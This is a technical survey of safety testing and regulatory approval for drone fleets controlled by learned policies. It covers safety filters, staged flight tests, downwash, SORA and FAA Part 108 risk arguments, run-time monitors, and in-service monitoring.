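In the hardware test, three Crazyflies flew through two shared waypoints and then landed at separate places. Cameras tracked their positions 100 times a second, and one laptop ran all three policies and sent a command every 0.1 seconds. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds using the policy trained with the filter and 25.29 seconds using the one trained without it. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others at its first waypoint, and that drone had to approach again. The paper gives only one time for each policy, so the flights illustrate how the filter can cause a delay but don't measure how often it does.

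The air taxi simulations were harder for the filter because the aircraft turn slowly, can't fly slower than 60 knots, and had to stay 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

| Scenario and training | Travel time (s) | Time in near collision | Time in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight aircraft merging, no safety training | 676 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Eight aircraft merging, filter only | 618 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
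| Eight aircraft merging, filter and conflict penalty | 451 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing, no safety training | 987 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing, filter only | 781 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Sixteen aircraft crossing, filter and conflict penalty | 661 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method shortened travel by a third in both the merging and crossing scenarios. It more than halved the time in near collision in the merging scenario but barely changed it in the crossing scenario. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near collisions in the crossing scenario. In the merging scenario, the full method produced more conflict but fewer near collisions than the policy without safety training, so time in conflict is a poor substitute for measuring separation.

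Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, that all flights take place at one height, and that the real drones did no sensing of their own.

### Taking the filter away

Gadipudi and colleagues use a filter to prevent collisions during training, then fly the drones without it. The filter handles all the drones' safety conditions in one calculation, which requires every drone's position and proposed command. With 20 drones, this calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands, while the policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone.

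A policy trained with a safety filter can become unsafe when the filter is switched off. In one experiment, three simulated drones learned to cross an area with four obstacles while the filter corrected their commands. Without the filter, the drones reached every goal but had a collision in 98.3 percent of episodes.

When a policy is trained with a safety filter active, the filter turns many different dangerous commands into the same safe one, so the learning algorithm credits the dangerous commands with the good result. The filter also keeps drones out of near-collisions, so the policy gets almost no practice at escaping from them.

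Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem by having the policy learn from the corrected commands that the drones executed. For the second, they place simulated drones on collision courses, calculate what the filter would do, and train the policy to imitate it. The drones never have to fly these situations. In the same test without a filter, learning from corrected commands reduced the collision rate to 8 percent. With the imitation added, there were no collisions in 300 episodes.

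Across all training settings, policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. The abstract describes these as episodes with multiple agents, but 600 had only one drone. When the researchers tested a policy trained with three drones in a setting with 16 drones and two obstacles, collisions occurred in 7 percent of episodes. Without the imitation step, collisions occurred in every episode.

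The system of Choi and colleagues depends on a filter that must receive correct positions throughout the flight. A policy that flies without the filter has fewer parts that can fail, but its safety depends on how closely it imitates the filter in the situations it meets. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound on the imitation error for drones that can change velocity instantly. For drones with realistic acceleration, the proof uses up most of the safety margin, so they rely on tests.

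In 17 of 18 real flights with three or five Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact. In those flights, the smallest distance between the centres of two drones was 18 centimetres, and propellers touch at 13 centimetres. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 27 percent.

### What to record when a filter is present

The most useful comparison is between the same flights with and without the filter, and it can be made safely in simulation. Zhang and colleagues did this for a single drone flying among obstacles, with 400 flights at each speed.

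| Target speed | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

At 9 metres per second, more than half of the flights with the filter failed, even though the paper says the filter projects commands onto a "provably safe set". The proof covers only the obstacle points that the drone has reconstructed from its depth camera, so it doesn't cover an obstacle that the camera detects too late. It also assumes that the drone can carry out the corrected command.

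Zhang and colleagues also report that the filter acted on 13 percent of control steps. Yan and colleagues found a similar correction rate, 12.7 percent, for a filter that uses a learned collision predictor. Their simulated drone completed 87 of 90 flights. The correction rate varied from 6 to 24 percent between routes, and all three failures happened on routes where it was above 10 percent. Three failures are too few to establish a pattern, but reporting the rate for each route lets readers look for one.

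How often a filter acts doesn't show how much it changes. A filter that nudges every fifth command by 1 percent is doing less than one that reverses a command once a minute. The strength of a correction can be expressed as a share of the largest command the drone accepts:

$$I_t = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{u}^{\text{safe}}_t - \mathbf{u}^{\text{policy}}_t \rVert}{u_{\max}}$$

A test report should include:

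- collisions and near collisions with the filter on and off, from the same starting situations
- the share of time steps in which $I_t$ exceeds a stated small value
- the median and 99th percentile of $I_t$ during corrections, and the longest unbroken series of them
- every time step with no admissible command, what the drone did, and how close it came to another aircraft
- every correction that arrived too late for the drone to use.

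These figures matter because filters fail too. Suppose a fault randomly disables the filter for the whole of one in every 1,000 flights. The policy that collides in 98.3 percent of unfiltered episodes would have about one collision per 1,000 flights from this fault alone. The policy trained to imitate the filter had no collisions in 300 unfiltered episodes, so its collision rate is probably below 1 percent, and the same fault would then cause fewer than one collision per 100,000 flights. With a working filter, both policies could have a collision count of zero.

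### Physics and delay

Some of what simulators leave out affects what the policy learns. Chiu and colleagues trained one version of their policy with harsher simulated collisions. In straight-line flight, the share of trials in which all eight drones succeeded fell from 88 to 2 percent. Although 33 percent of drones failed, only about 6 percent hit something, so most of the additional failures were missed goals. A designer who makes the crash model more realistic may therefore also have to adjust the rest of the training.

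Real collisions can also be milder than simulated ones. Batra and colleagues saw Crazyflies bump into each other or bounce off the ground and keep flying. Heavier drones with larger propellers can't be expected to do this, so the number of crashes in a Crazyflie test is a poor predictor of how many a delivery fleet would have after the same contacts.

Delay makes every measured distance out of date. If two drones approach each other at closing speed $w$ and the information is $\tau$ seconds old, they are $w\tau$ closer than measured. In the flights by Choi and colleagues, a drone kept the same command for 0.1 seconds. At the top closing speed of 2 metres per second, two drones would come 20 centimetres closer in that time, which is 40 percent of their safety distance. The filter needs a margin at least this large on top of the distance it is supposed to keep.

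### Positions from cameras on the wall

Motion capture removes much of the difficulty of real flight. Choi, Gadipudi, Batra and their colleagues all used it. So did *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), in which a filter steered a quadrotor around nine cylinders in three flights. The drone ran the filter on board 250 times a second, but the motion-capture cameras supplied its position and the researchers had entered the location and radius of every cylinder. Flights like these show that the calculation is fast enough and that the aircraft can follow the corrected commands, but they don't test whether the drone can find an obstacle.

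If each drone's estimate of its own position can be wrong by up to $e$, the estimated distance between two drones can be wrong by up to $2e$. A filter set to keep drones 0.5 metres apart could let two drones touch if each position estimate is wrong by half a metre, and its records would show no violation. The test therefore needs a separate measurement of the true positions.

Chiu and colleagues went further than the others by putting everything on board the drones. Six Crazyflies flew indoors and outdoors at up to 2 metres per second. Each estimated its motion from a downward-facing sensor, measured distances to obstacles 15 times a second, and received the positions of its two nearest neighbours by radio. At full speed, a drone would travel 13 centimetres between two distance readings, more than its own width.

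Their system also has a weakness that a simulator test wouldn't reveal. The simulated distance sensors never detected other drones, so on the real aircraft the program replaces any reading that contains a neighbour with the maximum, 2 metres. The policy then treats that direction as empty and depends on the radio to avoid the neighbour. The replacement could also hide an obstacle in the same part of the view. A test of this system should interrupt the radio while two drones approach each other.

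### Downwash

A drone stays up by pushing air down, and another drone that flies through this downwash loses lift. If only one side of it is in the stream, it also tips over to that side. The speed of the air at the rotors of a hovering drone is roughly

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{mg}{2\rho A}}$$

where $mg$ is the drone's weight, $\rho$ the density of air and $A$ the total area swept by the propellers. For a 1-kilogram quadrotor with four 25-centimetre propellers, this is 4.5 metres per second, and in the ideal case the stream speeds up to about 9 metres per second further down. A drone near the ground may have no room to recover.

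Batra and colleagues didn't include downwash in their simulator, but their real Crazyflies recovered from it, which is encouraging for very small drones. The flights by Choi and Gadipudi provide no evidence on this, because all their drones flew at the same height and none passed beneath another.

A barrier that uses plain distance treats a drone 1 metre above the same as one 1 metre to the side. Dividing the vertical distance by a factor $k$ corrects this:

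$$h = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + (z/k)^2} - D$$

With $D$ at 0.5 metres and $k$ at 3, a drone must stay 1.5 metres above another but may pass 0.5 metres beside it. The right $k$ depends on the aircraft. To measure it, an operator can hover one drone in a netted hall, fly another beneath it at decreasing vertical distances, and record how much height the lower drone loses and how far it tilts.

Collision counts tend to miss downwash accidents. If one drone's downwash makes a lower drone fall, the record will contain one impact with the ground and no contact between drones. Test reports should therefore list every sudden loss of height and the positions of any drones above.

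### Two drones at 13.65 metres per second

*Dashing for the Golden Snitch* trained drones to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible, and tested two of them in a space 5.5 metres square and 2 metres high. Each quadrotor weighed 305 grams and ran the policy on board, unchanged from simulation, while cameras supplied its position and orientation. The top speed was 13.65 metres per second, and the highest relative speed was 26.07. In a head-on test, the drones kept at least 35 centimetres apart.

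These results show that a policy trained with a simplified model of flight can control real quadrotors at very high speed. With a single drone, simulated and real flight differed by only 0.011 seconds. The highest relative speed and the 35-centimetre separation come from different tests, one with moving gates and one with drones meeting head-on, so they shouldn't be read as a single result.

In training with two drones, the collision penalty applied whenever their centres were within 30 centimetres of each other. The real drones' 35 centimetres is only 5 centimetres more, which also fits a policy that leaves no more room than its reward requires. The paper describes a "near-miss strategy" as a skill that the drones developed by themselves, but in a safety assessment those passes would count as near collisions.

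The paper doesn't report the number of real flights, so they provide little evidence of how often such drones would collide. Its simulations are more informative because they include thousands of trials. Depending on the track, drones averaged between 0 and 0.014 collisions each per trial when two flew together, and between 0.07 and 0.25 when three did. With five drones on a larger course, the average was 0.06. The hardware test used two drones, the number for which collisions were rarest in simulation. To confirm even the highest two-drone average in real flight, the researchers would need more than 200 trials without a collision.

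### From simulation to outdoor flight

A sensible order of tests adds one source of trouble at a time, so that a failure points to its cause.

| Stage | What it adds | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone in simulation | Behaviour without the filter | More collisions than the limit set beforehand |
| Policy and filter in simulation | Delay, sensor noise, lost messages | A near collision, or a time step with no admissible command that ends in one |
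| Simulation with the real autopilot software | Actual timing and command limits | Late corrections, or commands that the autopilot rejects |
| One real drone with simulated neighbours | Real motors and aerodynamics | Closer passes than the simulator predicts |
| Several drones in a netted hall, with motion capture | Radio traffic and downwash | Any contact or unexplained loss of height |
| The same hall with on-board sensing | Position errors and blind spots | Errors larger than the filter's margin |
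| Outdoors over empty ground | Wind, glare and satellite positioning | More frequent or stronger corrections than indoors |

In the sixth stage, the cameras only record the true positions. Yan and colleagues included the third stage, testing their filter in a simulator with a widely used autopilot program before the real flights.

A flight counts as closer than the simulator predicts if its closest approach is below the 5th percentile for simulated flights. If the simulator is accurate, about one flight in 20 will meet this criterion, and four or more out of 20 will do so only 1.6 percent of the time. Four such flights out of 20 is therefore a reasonable point at which to stop and correct the simulator.

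After simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested their drone on an indoor course, making ten flights at each of three speeds in four layouts. At 7 metres per second, the drone succeeded in nine of ten flights in the second-hardest layout and eight of ten in the hardest. They then trained a policy for less dense surroundings and flew the drone through a forest for more than 35 metres at an average of 7 metres per second. This progression is normal in exploratory research, but in a test programme meant to support a safety claim, two failures in ten indoor flights would have ruled out flying the drone outdoors.

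When the team fixes a problem by changing the policy, the filter or a sensor, it has to restart testing from the earliest stage that the change affects, which for a retrained policy is the first stage.

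## Making the safety argument for flights over people and in shared airspace

A drone that passes all these tests still needs permission to fly over people or among other aircraft. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft to fly in a specific area under specific procedures. The operator has to show that this use is safe enough, and a collision rate can support only part of that case.

### What authorities ask for

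In Europe, operators usually assess the riskier drone flights with the method in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019), from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA sorts operations into six levels, with safety objectives that get stricter at each level. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added SORA version 2.5 to the European Union's guidance and left version 2.0 in force.

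In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flights over people under its rule *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021). The FAA's proposed Part 108 would add general rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. Standards bodies supply the technical detail. ASTM's F3442 covers detect and avoid, and SAE and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324).

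| Rule or standard | Evidence | Unit | Use for a drone-to-drone collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORA 2.5 | Risk to uninvolved people and aircraft | Fatalities and mid-air collisions per flight hour | One input to the risk on the ground |
| FAA rule on flights over people | Impact tests | Foot-pounds of energy | None |
| Part 108 (proposed) | Tests against industry standards, an approved area, operating procedures | Depends on the standard | Possibly in a request to fly several drones |
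| ASTM F3442 | Encounters with crewed aircraft | Risk ratio | None |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Records of data, training and tests for stated conditions | Error measures chosen for the task | One test result among many |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | A documented development process | Objectives met | One test result among many |

SORA comes closest to requiring a rate. The targets in EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, for a defined group of operations, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. EASA chose them so that drones would put third parties at no greater risk than crewed aviation does.

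Both targets protect people and aircraft that are not involved in the operation. A collision between two drones of the same fleet doesn't count towards the mid-air target, because neither is an uninvolved aircraft, but the drones may still fall on somebody. Nearly all the collision rates published for learned multi-drone navigation are for collisions within a fleet, so they are evidence about the risk to people on the ground and not about the risk to uninvolved aircraft such as helicopters.

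SORA also separates how much safety a measure provides from how well the operator has proved it. JARUS's *Anexo E Niveles de integridad y garantia de los Objetivos de seguridad* (2024) calls the first integrity and the second assurance. A parachute that prevents nine out of ten deaths has the same integrity whether the evidence is a sales brochure or a hundred witnessed drops, but the drops provide much more assurance. Similarly, a collision rate of 0.1 percent carries more assurance when it comes from an outside laboratory than from the developer's own simulator.

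### Building the argument

Suppose an operator wants to fly up to 20 parcel drones, each weighing 3 kilograms, over a suburb at heights of up to 120 metres. A learned policy controls their speed along fixed routes. The safety argument begins with a description of this *intended use*, which should also include the weather, the time of day, the population below and other air traffic. If some of the evidence comes from different conditions, the operator has to explain why it still applies.

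The operator then finds the *hazards* by working backwards from two outcomes, a death on the ground and a collision with a crewed aircraft. A drone can fall because it hit another drone, but also because a motor failed or the battery ran out. It can hit a helicopter because it never detected the helicopter, or because its policy made it slow down for another drone and stop in the helicopter's path.

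SORA classes the worst of these events as loss of control of the operation. According to *AMC1 till art 11 SORA 2.0*, from the Swedish transport agency (Transportstyrelsen), this includes situations whose outcome depends largely on luck and situations that no contingency procedure could handle. A collision that breaks a propeller is a loss of control in this sense.

The safety argument includes, for each hazard, a claim that evidence could disprove. The closest published match for this fleet is the simulation by Sharifi and colleagues, in which 20 delivery drones flew crossing routes over a suburb of Dallas and passed within 100 metres of each other about once every 12 flight hours.

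| Claim | Evidence needed | What the published rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The drones rarely hit each other | Collisions per flight hour in the intended traffic | A rate of near collisions in simulation |
| Other faults rarely bring a drone down | Failure records for motors, batteries, software and radio | Nothing |
| A falling drone rarely kills | Impact tests, parachute tests, population density | Nothing |
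| The drones keep away from crewed aircraft | Sensor tests, a risk ratio, records of local traffic | Nothing, since all 20 aircraft were delivery drones |
| The real drones behave like the simulated ones | Staged flight tests | Nothing |

Four of the five claims have no support from the published figure, and they would have none even if the figure were zero.

The last step is to record the remaining doubt and what the operator will do about it. If nobody has tested a radio failure where two routes merge, the operator can test one, move the routes apart or let only one drone at a time through the merge. Claiming that the policy should generalise to this case does not reduce the doubt.

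### Harm to people below

The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is roughly

$$F = \lambda\,\rho\,A\,p$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of uncontrolled falls per flight hour, $\rho$ the number of people per square metre, $A$ the area in which a falling drone would strike someone, and $p$ the probability that a strike is fatal. A roof or a tree may protect people, so $p$ should allow for shelter.

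For illustration, take a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre, an area of 8 square metres and a 30 percent chance that a strike kills. Each fall then causes $0.004 \times 8 \times 0.3 = 0.0096$ deaths on average. Meeting the target of one death per million flight hours requires

$$\lambda < \frac{10^{-6}}{0.0096} \approx 10^{-4}$$

or fewer than one fall in about 10,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, the same drone could fall once every 100 hours and still meet the target. The policy and its collision rate could be identical in both places, so no collision rate is acceptable or unacceptable without a population density.

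The limit covers falls from every cause. If the operator reserves a tenth of it for collisions between drones, collisions may bring down at most one drone per 100,000 flight hours. Each collision brings down two drones, so this allows one collision per 200,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate directly takes about 600,000 flight hours without a collision.

To use the published rate, we first need to estimate what share of the passes within 100 metres would be contacts. Suppose two drones touch when their centres are 2 metres apart. If all the drones fly at the same height and their miss distances are evenly spread, 2 percent of the passes are contacts. If the drones are also scattered vertically over the same range, the share falls to $(2/100)^2$, or 0.04 percent.

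With two drones lost in each collision, the published rate corresponds to one lost drone every 300 flight hours under the first assumption and one every 15,000 under the second. Even the lower rate is more than six times what the operator's risk budget allows for collisions. The true rate could also lie outside this range, because a policy that avoids other drones changes the distribution of miss distances. An authority would be right to ask for a direct count of contacts instead.

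The FAA's existing rule divides flights over people into four categories. The first three depend on the risk of injury, and the fourth depends on a certificate of airworthiness. In the second category, a strike must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy would. In the third, the limit is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and the drone may not fly over open-air assemblies.

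These limits restrict how badly a strike can hurt someone, regardless of how often strikes happen, so a policy that never collides would not help a drone meet them. Without air resistance, a rigid 3-kilogram drone would reach 34 joules of kinetic energy after falling only 1.2 metres. Real drones can bend or break on impact and transfer only part of their energy, so a manufacturer needs impact tests as well as a calculation. A parachute reduces the energy by slowing the drone, which has 24 joules at 4 metres per second.

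The proposed Part 108 would instead use five categories of population density, with more restrictions in each successive category. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would ban flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts and crowded parks. In the calculation above, a crowd of one person per square metre would cut the permitted rate of falls by a factor of 250.

### Collisions with crewed aircraft

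For crewed aircraft, the corresponding calculation is

$$M = n_0\,R\,k$$

where $M$ is the number of mid-air collisions per flight hour, $n_0$ the number of near mid-air collisions that would happen without avoidance, $R$ the risk ratio and $k$ the share of near collisions that end in contact. Only $R$ describes the avoidance system. The local traffic largely determines $n_0$, and $k$ depends on the size of the aircraft and how they pass each other.

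ASTM F3442 limits the risk ratio $R$. Earlier editions allowed at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against aircraft that don't. For the same two groups, they allowed the drone to lose well clear at most 0.40 and 0.50 times as often as it would without avoidance. SORA's limit depends on the airspace. Under JARUS's *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), the highest permitted ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.33 and then 0.1 as the collision risk that remains after planning rises.

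Suppose the parcel drones would have one near collision with a crewed aircraft in 50,000 flight hours without avoiding action, and that one in 50 of these would be a contact. With a risk ratio of 0.18, the rate is $0.00002 \times 0.18 \times 0.02 = 7.2 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions per flight hour, which meets the target of $10^{-7}$. With a ratio of 0.30, it is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which doesn't. A system can therefore satisfy the ASTM limit for silent aircraft and still miss the target in a particular place.

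An operator can also fly where there is so little traffic that avoidance hardly matters. JARUS's *Anexo I Glosario de terminos* (2024) defines atypical airspace to include places where a drone would encounter a crewed aircraft less than once in a million flight hours. An encounter here means coming within 3,000 feet (914 metres) horizontally and 350 feet (107 metres) vertically. If fewer than one encounter in ten ended in a collision, the drone would meet the target of $10^{-7}$ without any avoidance.

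By the rule of three, showing that traffic is this rare takes about three million hours of observation without an encounter. An operator could get that many hours from a year of radar records at 350 similar sites, but the sites must have similar air traffic, including occasional visitors such as a crop duster that may work a field for only one week a year.

The same principle applies to flights close to the ground or to buildings. Titan, a Kansas security company, has permission to fly drones up to 50 feet (15 metres) above the ground or the highest object on a property. Its president told Aerospace America that this is safe and affordable because the drones don't need a detect-and-avoid system. The safety argument for such a flight needs a height limit and proof that the drone obeys it.

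Elsewhere, the avoidance system first has to detect the other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight by December 2025. Most relied on receivers for ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its position from satellite navigation at least once a second. Drone companies told GAO that they can detect aircraft that broadcast ADS-B from miles away.

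Many gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters don't have to carry ADS-B, and some police and military aircraft may switch it off. Hills can block its signal, and false or jammed satellite navigation signals make it useless. US transportation officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

If one in five dangerous encounters involves an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, and the drone has only an ADS-B receiver, its risk ratio for those encounters is 1. Even a policy that avoids every broadcasting aircraft then has an overall risk ratio of 0.2. Further training can't lower this ratio, because the policy never receives the information it would need to avoid the other aircraft.

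A second sensor, such as a camera, microphone or ground radar, can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but the people GAO interviewed described a weakness in each. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, wind and road noise interfere with microphones, and some ground radars have a short range and are hard to move. Sensors carried on the drone also add weight, which makes it more dangerous to anything it hits. An operator who adds one to reduce the risk in the air should therefore recalculate the risk on the ground.

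### Part 108 and the right of way

The FAA published its Part 108 proposal on 7 August 2025, and by law it has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the rule, which it had received on 10 July. Until the rule takes effect, operators continue to apply for waivers and exemptions. The details below come from the proposal.

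Part 108 would cover flights at or below 400 feet (122 metres) by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms). Manufacturers would test the drones against standards agreed by industry and accepted by the FAA, and the drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Operators would need approval for their area. Companies with small, lower-risk fleets could obtain a permit fairly quickly, while larger or heavier fleets would need a certificate and a safety management system.

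The FAA summary gives no maximum collision rate, but it says the agency would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. The operator of a fleet with a learned policy would probably have to present such a rate during that evaluation.

The most disputed part is who gives way. At present, small drones must yield to all other aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that Part 108 drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, except when the crewed aircraft

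- is broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated category.

The International Cessna 120-140 Association describes a Category 5 area as anywhere within half a mile of a population-map cell containing at least 2,500 people. Only in these areas and in Class B and C airspace would drones have to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position.

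The best argument for the change is that it makes whoever can detect the other aircraft yield. A drone can detect a broadcasting aircraft at long range and move away. Detecting a silent one requires extra sensors on every drone, which some commenters told the FAA are too expensive and unproven. A pilot could instead carry a cheap portable transmitter and keep the right of way. Some commenters called mandatory transmitters the only workable way to control collision risk at low altitude.

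Pilots' groups object that aircraft not broadcasting their position often can't yield. In General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association points out that a balloon may be unable to avoid a drone even with plenty of warning. It wants drones to detect and avoid other aircraft in all airspace. AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, argues that the FAA misunderstands how many crewed aircraft fly at low altitude. VAI's *Part 108* adds that helicopter pilots would have to work out the population density below them to know who had the right of way.

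The transmitters are not yet a complete solution either. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation to ask which approved alternatives to ADS-B exist, how soon manufacturers could supply them, and whether the devices can warn a pilot when they stop working.

The objection seems strongest when, over the countryside, a drone with only an ADS-B receiver meets an aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. The drone can't detect the aircraft, and the aircraft's pilot, who has the legal duty to yield, may not see a small drone in time. The drone's own identification signal is little help, because it wasn't designed to warn pilots and its range varies greatly between devices. If the pilot doesn't see the drone in time, avoiding a collision depends on chance.

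A change in the law therefore doesn't change the risk ratio by itself. An operator who claims that crewed aircraft will yield needs evidence from flight trials that pilots see the drone early enough when they don't know where it is. Without that evidence, the operator should assume in the test encounters that the crewed aircraft flies straight on.

### Planned and in-flight separation

SORA separates measures taken before a flight from those taken during it. Under JARUS's *Anexo C Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigacion estrategica* (2024), an operator can lower the assessed collision risk by restricting where and when the drones fly, or by relying on routes and rules that everyone in the airspace shares. Detect and avoid then has to deal with the remaining risk during the flight.

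The industry disagrees on how much each should contribute. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing, the delivery company, and Robinson, a helicopter manufacturer, differ on this.

The case for planning is strongest for encounters between drones. Software can check the routes before takeoff, and an inspector can review that software. The drones don't have to detect each other, which matters because US rules generally prohibit them from transmitting ADS-B, partly to avoid overloading the frequency. The evidence is also easier to collect, because the operator needs to show how often drones leave their reserved space, which happens more often than a collision and so is quicker to measure. Delivery companies in North Texas already coordinate their flights this way, and the FAA has concluded from their experience that industry can run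 much of the system itself.

In-flight avoidance has the stronger case when other aircraft don't take part in the planning. An ambulance helicopter takes off without reserving a route, a balloon goes where the wind takes it, and a drone with a failing motor leaves its planned path. Better planning software can't prevent a collision with an aircraft whose path is missing from its data.

If $s$ is the share of potential conflicts in which both aircraft take part in planning, and planning fails to resolve a fraction $f$ of these, the share left for in-flight avoidance is

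$$(1-s) + s f$$

If 90 percent of conflicts are between participating drones and planning fails to resolve 1 percent of those, 10.9 percent of all conflicts remain. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1 percent reduces this only to 10.1 percent. But if 99.9 percent of conflicts are between participating drones, the same improvement reduces the remainder from 1.1 to 0.2 percent. The disagreement is therefore largely about which traffic a fleet will meet, which an operator can measure.

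The failure rates of planning and avoidance can be multiplied only if the avoidance rate holds for the conflicts that planning missed. If planning leaves 1 percent of conflicts unresolved and avoidance fails in 10 percent of those, the combined failure rate is 0.1 percent. But the same fault can cause both to fail. For example, a satellite navigation fault can push a drone out of its reserved space and also corrupt the position that its avoidance system uses. The calculation should therefore use the failure rate of avoidance in tests that begin with a planning failure.

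A learned policy can also disrupt a plan that reserves space for each drone, because a drone that swerves to avoid another may enter space reserved for a third. The operator can keep the policy inside its reserved space, for example by letting it change only the drone's speed along a fixed route, or can let it leave in an emergency. If the policy is allowed to leave, the tests have to count the new conflicts it causes outside that space.

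### Can a learned policy be approved on its own?

Developers of conventional aviation software start from written requirements and trace every piece of code back to one of them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no line of code for avoiding a drone that approaches from the left, so developers cannot trace that behavior to a requirement in the same way. Regulators and engineers disagree on whether other evidence can replace this tracing or whether a conventional monitor must always be able to override the policy.

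EASA tries to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance, described in its machine learning guidance, last expanded in 2024. The developer defines the component's operating conditions, shows that the training and test data cover them, and estimates its performance on unseen data. The developer must also give users suitable explanations of what the component does and reduce the remaining risks. ARP6983/ED-324 takes a similar approach and requires records that connect the system's requirements to the data, the trained model and the final software on the aircraft. The amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be.

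Neither the 2024 guidance nor the joint standard was written mainly for policies like those in this field. The guidance leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, and the standard began with supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learning policy produces its own training data as it flies, so a reviewer would have no fixed set to inspect and would instead have to examine the simulator, the distribution of starting situations, the reward and the discount factor.

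Supporters of approving the policy itself can point to mathematical proofs of safety properties. In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved such properties for small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger uncrewed aircraft. For example, it could prove that a network would not output the all-clear for any input within a stated range, including inputs that no test had covered.

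A monitor also has drawbacks. It may override the policy needlessly, as in the flight by Choi and colleagues where a filter forced a drone to repeat its approach. When three or more drones meet, it may have no safe command left, and only a better policy can keep the drones out of that situation.

In run-time assurance, which ASTM covers in a separate standard, F3269, a simple, conventionally written program monitors a complex one and switches to a safe fallback when a limit is about to be broken. The argument for this arrangement is that the monitor is much easier to test than the complex program. An operator might, for example, have to show fewer than one collision in 100,000 flight hours.

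| | Policy alone | Policy with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests must show | Less than one collision in 100,000 hours | The policy needs rescuing less than once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails in less than one rescue in 1,000 |
| Testing without a failure | 300,000 flight hours | 300 flight hours and 3,000 staged rescues |
| After retraining the policy | Repeat all of it | Repeat the 300 hours, and the rescues if the new policy gets into different situations |

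The saving is very large, but it depends on the staged rescues resembling real ones and on the monitor not failing for the same reason as the policy. If both use the same position estimate, an error of 2 metres can cause the policy to fly a drone into danger and also prevent the monitor from detecting it. The combined result also has less than 95 percent confidence, because either of the two tests could have given a good result by chance.

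The mathematical proofs show what command the network gives for a certain input, but not whether the sensor supplied the right input or whether a group of drones following those commands stays apart. The ACAS Xu networks also had only five inputs. A policy that receives the positions and velocities of six neighbours has more than 36, and the number of cases to check can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

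For flights over people, the safety argument based on the monitor is currently the stronger one, provided the drone has a safe fallback. A fixed-wing drone can't stop and hover, so its monitor has to step in earlier and needs a clear escape route, which other traffic may block. The monitor should also have its own sensor, or at least an independent way to detect errors in the shared one.

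## Monitoring a fleet in service and learning from accidents

A safety argument includes predictions of how often drones will pass close to each other, how often the filter will correct them and what traffic they will meet. Once the fleet is flying, its operator can check these predictions against flight records. Collisions are too rare to provide this check. A fleet that flies 1,000 hours a week and just meets the parcel operator's limit of one collision per 200,000 flight hours will have about one collision every four years.

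### What to record

The most useful records are ones that the operator can compare with an earlier test.

| Record | Compare it with | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to each aircraft and obstacle | The distribution in simulation | Denser traffic or larger position errors |
| Near misses per flight hour | The rate in the safety argument | Encounters that the tests left out |
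| Frequency and strength of filter corrections | The staged flight tests | A policy that gets into trouble more often than before |
| Disagreement between sensors that measure the same thing | The error margin built into the filter | A dirty, worn or misled sensor |
| Flight time outside the tested conditions | The intended use | Hours that the existing evidence doesn't cover |

Differences between sensor readings can reveal a fault even when a flight ends normally. A drone can measure its height with satellite navigation, air pressure and lidar, which uses a laser to measure distance. If two of these measurements differ by more than their known errors can explain, at least one is wrong.

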